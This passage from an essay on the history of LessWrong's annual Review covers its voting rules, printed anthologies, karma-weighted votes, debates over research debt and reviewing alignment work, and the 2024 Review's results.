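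Each voter had to combine all of this into one number. Some of the disagreement was about who the book was for. One commenter asked whether the collection was meant to set a standard for members or to show outsiders what the community had achieved, since an author's reputation might matter only for the second purpose. Another reader, commenting on *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, the January 2020 post that opened the vote, asked whether the team was aiming for worldwide acclaim or for something solid that the community could hold on to.

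One voter who had spent many points against the post defended this in the comments on Arnold's assessment. The voter considered the essay only mediocre on its intellectual merits, but had understood the vote to be about whether it belonged in a "Best of 2018", all things considered, and thought including it would send a very bad message to some of LessWrong's readers. The voter apologised if this went against the organisers' intentions and suggested a separate process for raising such concerns, in public or with the moderators.

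Arnold replied that the voter had done nothing wrong and that the system was badly designed. Arnold had deliberately chosen a single vote. If the team had asked only about the quality of the reasoning and then used the answers to fill a book, honest voters would have lost influence to strategic ones.

For the next Review he proposed something closer to a survey, with questions about whether people had thought about a post's ideas in the past year, whether the ideas seemed important, and how good the reasoning was. Voters would also say whether the post belonged in a book for the public or in a journal for readers who already knew the background. They could then call a post important and still oppose printing it.

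Asking voters more questions about each post would not necessarily have produced more information. In the discussion of quadratic voting, one commenter worried about a halo effect, in which people who like something rate it highly on every scale. When the commenter tried rating the posts for both importance and reasoning, the two scores were nearly the same for all but a few posts. While planning the voting page, Raemon had considered letting voters attach labels to posts, such as "I appreciated this post's rigor", a lighter solution that might have identified the few that differed.

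### Revisions, open disputes and a ten-year bet

Arnold found the effect on authors the hardest to judge so soon. He had enjoyed seeing people discuss his own nominated posts and guessed that other authors felt the same. He knew of at least four people who had updated a post for the Review, but two of them, himself included, worked for LessWrong, and he gave those cases little weight.

In December 2020, a user commenting on *The LessWrong 2019 Review* asked whether the first Review had led to any better explanations, since the book's table of contents suggested that it mostly reprinted the originals. Someone replied that at least three people had substantially rewritten their posts, a small share of the 75 nominees. Many more authors wrote about how their views had changed, which takes less work and leaves the original explanation unchanged.

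One commenter feared rewrites would make old discussions hard to follow and might remove what had made a post good. Arnold pointed to an unfinished feature that let readers open earlier versions of a post and marked comments written before a major revision. The commenter said this dealt with the immediate concern.

Arnold praised the debate about "Realism about Rationality" but had no strong sense that any dispute over controversial posts had been settled. He thought the votes at least showed how controversial each post was. Every post had at least five positive votes, and all but one had at least one negative vote. But the totals did not show why people voted that way, which was also a weakness of the planned 1–10 ratings.

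Some claims went largely unchecked. Yudkowsky's "Local Validity" made assumptions about a decline in public reasoning, and another user, Eli Tyre, had asked in a post whether the decline had happened. Arnold still hoped that someone would investigate the question thoroughly, but he admitted that the team had not offered a good enough reward for so much work. The essay came third even though Arnold had already named it as one that made important points but also some unjustified claims.

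He was more encouraged by the state of the site. Looking back at 2017, he found perhaps five authors besides Yudkowsky whose posts excited him, while the 2018 Review featured around 40 authors. He also thought researchers had made a lot of concrete progress on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He felt more ownership of the site's work but could not tell whether other users did.

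Arnold expected most of the Review's value to come slowly, through better incentives for authors. He bet that if LessWrong kept holding some kind of long-term review, it would have "demonstrably better epistemics" in a decade, meaning better standards of reasoning. He did not say how to measure this. One critic of the results had asked what failure would have looked like. A team member replied that it was not obvious that the Review had been worth it, because many of the benefits would build up over time and be hard to measure.

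### The printed books

The plan for a book, at least, had a result that people could check. In December 2020, more than ten months after the vote, Ben Pace's *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* announced a set called *A Map that Reflects the Territory*. Pace had made it with Jacob Lagerros of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and the rest of the LessWrong team. Its five pocket-sized books, on epistemology, agency, coordination, curiosity and alignment, held 41 of the top-voted essays, along with some of the comments and reviews and a few extra pieces for context. The set names 23 authors, including Alexander and Yudkowsky, and has more than 40 redesigned graphs.

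Pace aimed the books at the occasional readers Arnold had in mind, and at people who read better away from a screen. The books cost $29 including shipping, and the team soon sold 1,000 copies. After the vote, a critic had doubted that many more people would want the book than had voted, and thought the project made little sense even if it sold 1,000 copies. A reader later returned to that thread to report the sales and admitted to being surprised too. The team still lost money on the first print run, and the sales figure doesn't show how many copies went to newcomers rather than people who already knew the essays.

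The team first planned to call the set "The LessWrong Review 2018", but left the year out of the final title because people who heard that name thought the contents would be out of date or that they would have to buy each year's book in order. One commenter found the new title misleading because buyers might expect the best LessWrong posts ever written on each subject, rather than the best from a single year.

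## How the reasons changed in later Reviews, 2020–2026

The second Review opened at the start of December 2020, a day after the first set of books went on sale. This time Habryka wrote the announcement, *The LessWrong 2019 Review*. He called the Review a tradition and said it would help build "an ongoing canon" of the site's most important insights. A year earlier, Arnold had told Tenoke that one year was too short to decide what everyone should read, and that only a few posts from each Review might ever qualify. Habryka did not describe a later stage for choosing those few posts.

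Habryka kept Arnold's three goals with one small change. Arnold had wanted common knowledge about controversial posts, while Habryka wanted it about the most important ones. Arnold used the new wording himself in 2021. It suited the first Review, which had ranked posts rather than settled disputes.

Habryka also argued that LessWrong should be a home for "Long Content", where people could build on ideas over decades. New readers could find collections of Yudkowsky's and Alexander's older work but very little by anyone else. Habryka wished that someone had made him a "best of 2012" when he first arrived, and he suggested a ten-year Review to find the best posts from 2010 onwards.

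### Research debt

His other argument was about research debt, which Arnold had mentioned in his 2018 essay. Habryka thought authors needed a reason to clean up ideas that had turned out to be important but were badly presented. Authors would learn from the Review which of their posts contained such ideas. Other people would see which concepts still had no good explanation after a year, and might write one.

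One commenter thought this stretched the term "distillation". The article that introduced research debt proposed distillation as the solution, and distillation takes far more work than correcting errors and polishing prose. The commenter suspected that, as often happens, a term for demanding work had gained a good reputation and people had started applying it to easier work. Another reader had the same reaction but still considered the Review a step in the right direction.

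The team replied that it hoped the Review would identify essays with good ideas and poor presentation, so that other people could write new explanations or the authors could rewrite them thoroughly. It was not relying on light editing. One team member wanted to go further and expect authors to substantially improve their posts before the posts went into the book, but admitted that this was a lot to ask of busy people and that colleagues disagreed.

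Another commenter preferred new posts to rewritten ones, because heavy editing hides how the author was thinking at the time, and noted that textbooks and good survey papers are not edited versions of old papers. This is a reasonable defence of leaving old posts alone, but it causes trouble for a process that judges one year at a time. The discussion turned to "simulacra", a theory about how people's statements lose their connection to reality. The user Benquo had written the original post, and Mowshowitz was explaining the idea in later posts that would belong to the next Review. A commenter worried that such an idea could be left out of both Reviews if the original was too rough and the best explanation was not original enough, and suggested judging ideas as well as posts. The team had no good interface for that, and advised people to say in their nominations when they meant the whole concept.

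Later announcements did not mention research debt again. A team member had conceded in the same discussion that there was "a decent chance" the Review would fail at this goal.

### Who gets to vote

Habryka opened both nominations and voting to anyone who had registered before 1 January 2019. He chose the date because the Review was looking for posts with a long-term effect on people, which only people who had been around at the time could report. His only stated reason for dropping the 1,000-karma threshold was that he was curious whether users above it would vote differently from users as a whole. The team would publish separate results for the two groups, and he expected to give about 70% of the attention to the high-karma ranking and 30% to the ranking from all users.

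A registration date is a rough test of memory, because it excluded people who had joined in March 2019 and read everything since, while admitting people who had registered in 2012 and hardly visited again. Habryka offered exceptions to longtime readers who had never opened an account.

In *The 2023 LessWrong Review* (Raemon, 2024), Arnold reconsidered how much each user's vote should count. By then, users with at least 1,000 karma had three times the voting power of users with less. He thought this cutoff was arbitrary and gave too little weight to people who had shown good judgement for much longer. He planned a sliding scale on which a vote would count for nothing at zero karma and once at 500, with each further doubling of karma adding one, so that a user with 4,000 karma would count four times. In the end the team multiplied each person's Review votes by the strength of their strong vote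 on the site, and did so again the following year. The Review therefore still uses karma to weight votes, although Arnold called karma "a pretty messy indicator" and one reason for holding a Review is that karma misjudges posts.

### Important rather than printable

*The 2020 Review* (Raemon, 2021), which announced the third Review, started from a broader problem. Arnold wrote that people are confused about which intellectual work is valuable because they rarely get a clear signal that they have worked out something that matters. Some of the comments supported him. The site had just given users a page showing their own past upvotes, and one user did not remember many of the posts they had strongly upvoted in 2020, though they granted that this might reflect their memory more than the posts. Another said that a post could seem valuable on first reading and then never come to mind again.

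In the first two Reviews, people had officially voted on what should go into a book. This gave them a definite question, but it was unfair to important work that was dull or too long to print. Arnold now asked them to judge how important an intellectual contribution each post had made. The moderators would decide the reward afterwards, which might be a place in an anthology or an eventual textbook, or prize money. The new question removed one cause of the trouble over "Affordance Widths", when voters had disagreed about whether they were judging the essay or its fitness to represent the community.

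The voting scale combined importance and soundness, which Arnold's earlier idea for a survey would have separated. A vote of 1 meant a post was good, 4 meant it was quite important, and 9 meant it was a crucial piece of progress. A negative vote meant the post was some mixture of misleading, harmful and unimportant. During the next Review, a user noticed that the two halves of the scale did not match, because if +9 meant extremely important, −9 should mean extremely unimportant.

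These votes also replaced nominations. Arnold put the number of posts under consideration at 1,500 for the 2018 Review, fewer than Pace had counted at the time, and 3,000 for the 2020 Review. With an early ranking, reviewers could see which posts deserved a closer look and skip the ones everybody found mediocre.

Arnold added one new aim, to help authors turn from hobbyists into professionals who could research and write full time. He had considered letting readers support authors all year round, as on the newsletter platform Substack, but feared that the money would go to tribal and political writing. He was less worried about this during the Review, when people were comparing many posts and asking which had been valuable. He proposed a donation button on each successful post, and suggested $20 to $50 for one that had slightly improved a reader's life. By the time of *Voting Results for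 the 2020 Review* (Raemon, 2022), the buttons sent money to a common prize pool instead of directly to the authors. The vote was much larger than the first one, with 211 people casting 2,877 votes, or about 14 each.

### From books to web pages

The team printed 4,000 sets of the 2018 books and sold almost all of them. More than 300 were left in Australia because, according to a team member, nobody had really considered how small the country was. A second set followed in December 2021 with 59 essays, and a third in August 2023. Arnold had declined in 2021 to promise any more anthologies, and in December 2023 Habryka ended them, announcing in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (habryka, 2023) that there would be no books for 2021 or 2022. Each year's set had taken four or five months of staff time, and the books had lost money once that time was counted. The team also had less funding than before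 and more demands from other projects.

A reader did not understand why printing took so long if the team planned to make an ebook anyway. A team member had once thought the same, but each of the three sets had taken hundreds of hours, sometimes over a thousand. For example, trimming a quarter of an inch from the margins meant looking through about 1,000 pages again to check that nothing had broken. One staff member estimated the annual cost at $20,000 to $40,000. Another thought it was ten times that, because taking one person away from such a small team slowed everyone else down, and the first agreed that $200,000 might be closer.

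The reader who had asked about printing also told the team that some people who did not read LessWrong had bought a set after seeing the reader's own. The team gave up that kind of reach when it stopped printing, but the new format made the winners more visible to people already on the site. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (Pace, 2024) announced that the top 50 posts of each year now had their own artwork and appeared on a new page called "The LeastWrong". One reader disliked the giant picture above otherwise sober text and worried that people would choose posts for their looks. Others later made a similar complaint about the page of winners, and the team added a short summary of each post.

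Arnold had thought one advantage of print was that it gave authors a deadline for correcting their posts. A web page sets no such deadline, because authors can correct it at any time, but it has more room for criticism. Arnold thought the biggest problem with past Reviews was that people had too little incentive to write thoughtful reviews. The team had tried to make up for this by awarding prizes of $50 to $200 to 31 of the 227 reviews of 2022 posts. But critiques soon dropped out of sight, and someone who followed a link to a post years later might never see them. From the 2023 Review onwards, any review with at least 10 karma appeared next to the winning post on the page of winners and on the home page, so a good objection could stay attached to a post even if it won.

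### Work from elsewhere, and bad posts

For the 2021 Review, the team let users enter writing from other sites. Announcing this in December 2022, the team called it a last-minute decision that might be a terrible idea. They wanted to know if the best post on LessWrong was only the tenth best thing the community had read that year, and why good ideas were missing from the site. They also wanted to give influential work from elsewhere the same scrutiny as LessWrong's own posts. Arnold kept the option in 2024 and added a tool for importing papers and blog posts. Much research on the dangers of AI appears elsewhere, and he thought LessWrong should take account of the whole literature, including work that nobody had written up as a blog post.

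The 2021 Review also raised the question of whether a yearly vote could show if the site was making progress. One user had read all the 2021 posts with more than 100 karma and felt excited about very few. A team member replied that they had long wanted the Review to allow clearer comparisons between years, mainly to tell whether the team's own work was succeeding. The design didn't really permit this, because different people vote each year and they don't vote consistently. The team had considered asking people to compare posts in pairs, but thought it would take too much engineering. The team member suggested dividing each post's score by the number of voters and counting how many posts passed a given level. This would correct for turnout, but not for changes in voters' standards.

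Another user wanted a "Mistakes Review" of things the community had got wrong. The existing rules made this difficult because a post needed positive votes to go forward. When the same point came up in 2023, Habryka argued that negative votes were also good evidence that a post deserved a review, since somebody had made the effort to warn people about it. A colleague agreed, and thought it would be terrible if the Review passed over a prominent post just because every voter considered it bad. Another team member replied that many posts are bad and nobody can review them all, so reviewers should first check that someone had valued the post. The following year's rules required two positive votes, so an influential mistake can still be reviewed, but only if at least two people think well of the post.

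### Arnold's "side effect"

In December 2024 Arnold said that the purposes most people knew about, finding the best posts and rewarding lasting work, made up only about half of the reason for the Review. He was more excited about what he called its side effect, which was that people would spend two months looking as a group at how ideas fitted together. He thought the vote mattered because it gave them something to argue over. He did not think anyone could build a system that directly rewarded people for reaching a deep understanding.

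Every November, Arnold wondered whether the Review was worth the effort, since the team could just hold a one-week vote. Every year he changed his mind once he started reviewing, because it helped him think about the bigger picture. This was a different kind of argument from the one he made in 2019. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a community had thought more deeply than whether a book existed or an author had revised a post, and Arnold's evidence was mainly his own experience.

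He presented taking part as a civic duty and set a minimum that busy people could manage. He asked them to spend about 30 minutes on nominations, write two short reviews and three more informative ones, and vote on at least six posts. He wanted the informative reviews to tell voters something specific, such as "I've linked this to ~7 people and it helped them understand X," which he found more useful than praise.

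The team had meanwhile relaxed some of the precautions it took for the first vote, when it hid authors' names and showed the posts in random order. Arnold said the team now cared more about helping people sort through a long list, and asked whether hiding names on the voting page still served a purpose. One reader thought it didn't, since anyone who opened a post to refresh their memory would see who wrote it.

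### A review for alignment research

In January 2023, the team tried to extend the Review to a specific field with a post calling for reviews of AI alignment work. Many people in the field had told the team they wished it had more of a review process. The team had hesitated to create an official one, partly because researchers had not agreed on basic methods and would struggle to agree on standards of quality. The team proposed using the LessWrong Review as a trial. Users had already nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021.

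The post named the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah as one of those who had asked for more review, but his reply was sceptical. He agreed that much alignment work was confused or lacked arguments for its claims. But he said reviewers could fix this only if they had better judgement than the authors, which he thought unlikely. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing at all, whereas he usually wanted reviews to address the details. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, said he felt much the same.

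Arnold called this position "self-defeatingly wrong". Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so at least some competent reviewers existed. They could review only the work they found promising, and one careful review was useful even if nobody else wrote one. If the highest-rated posts were controversial, a collection could print them with short dissents from other researchers.

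Shah answered that he already wrote technical reviews, usually in private and for the papers' authors. He said that doing so publicly might take ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds. He also argued that the field didn't need a review to discover that its work was controversial. Another commenter objected that a reviewer doesn't have to be better than the author, only prone to different mistakes. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case, but he still didn't expect the reviewers to catch much.

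Timing may explain some of this disagreement. Arnold thought it plausible that detailed criticism was most useful soon after publication and that judgements about the bigger picture were better two years later. If so, the delay he had been surest about in 2019 helps a community see which ideas it has used, but is a poor way to catch errors before others rely on them. One researcher in the discussion wanted a separate journal that would pay reviewers and return first reviews within about two weeks.

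### The Effective Altruism Forum's decade in review

The EA Forum, a neighbouring community, had already borrowed the format in December 2021 for a review of the best writing from its first decade. Its organisers wanted to know which ideas had held up and influenced what people did. *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review* pointed to reviews from LessWrong's first year as examples and quoted Habryka on distinguishing an interesting hypothesis from a robust argument. The organisers also kept LessWrong's rule that a post needed a review to reach the final vote.

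The organisers avoided some of the difficulties of a yearly contest by covering a decade at once. Voters could compare an early statement of an idea with a later and clearer one, and the oldest posts were much older than anything in LessWrong's first Review. But voters also had more to remember, and they had had less time to judge recent posts than older ones.

### The 2024 Review

On LessWrong's page about the Review, which Pace last edited in January 2026, the team describes it as "kind of like our site's peer review process", although in 2018 Arnold had doubted that the site should have anything formally called peer review. The team has also been trying to keep people thinking about the Review all year, partly through prediction markets in which users bet on which posts will do well. These markets give authors an early but uncertain sign of whether others expect their work to last.

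The 2024 Review opened on 1 December 2025, and the team published the results in February 2026. LessWrong users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024. Of the nominated posts, 196 (about 4% of the year's posts) got at least one review and a positive vote total. The team chose to display the top 50. Joe Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top 50.

There were 94 reviewers, up from 39 in the first Review, and 363 voters, up from 59, though many more people were now eligible. Only 135 voted on six or more posts, the minimum Arnold had suggested a year earlier. The team member who published the results singled out Zack Davis as the reviewer readers disagreed with most, and said that at least one of his reviews had influenced their own vote, which few other reviews had done.

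Each Review since the second has opened between 1 and 5 December, so the 2025 Review was due at the start of December 2026. The team does not appear to have announced it by 5 December.
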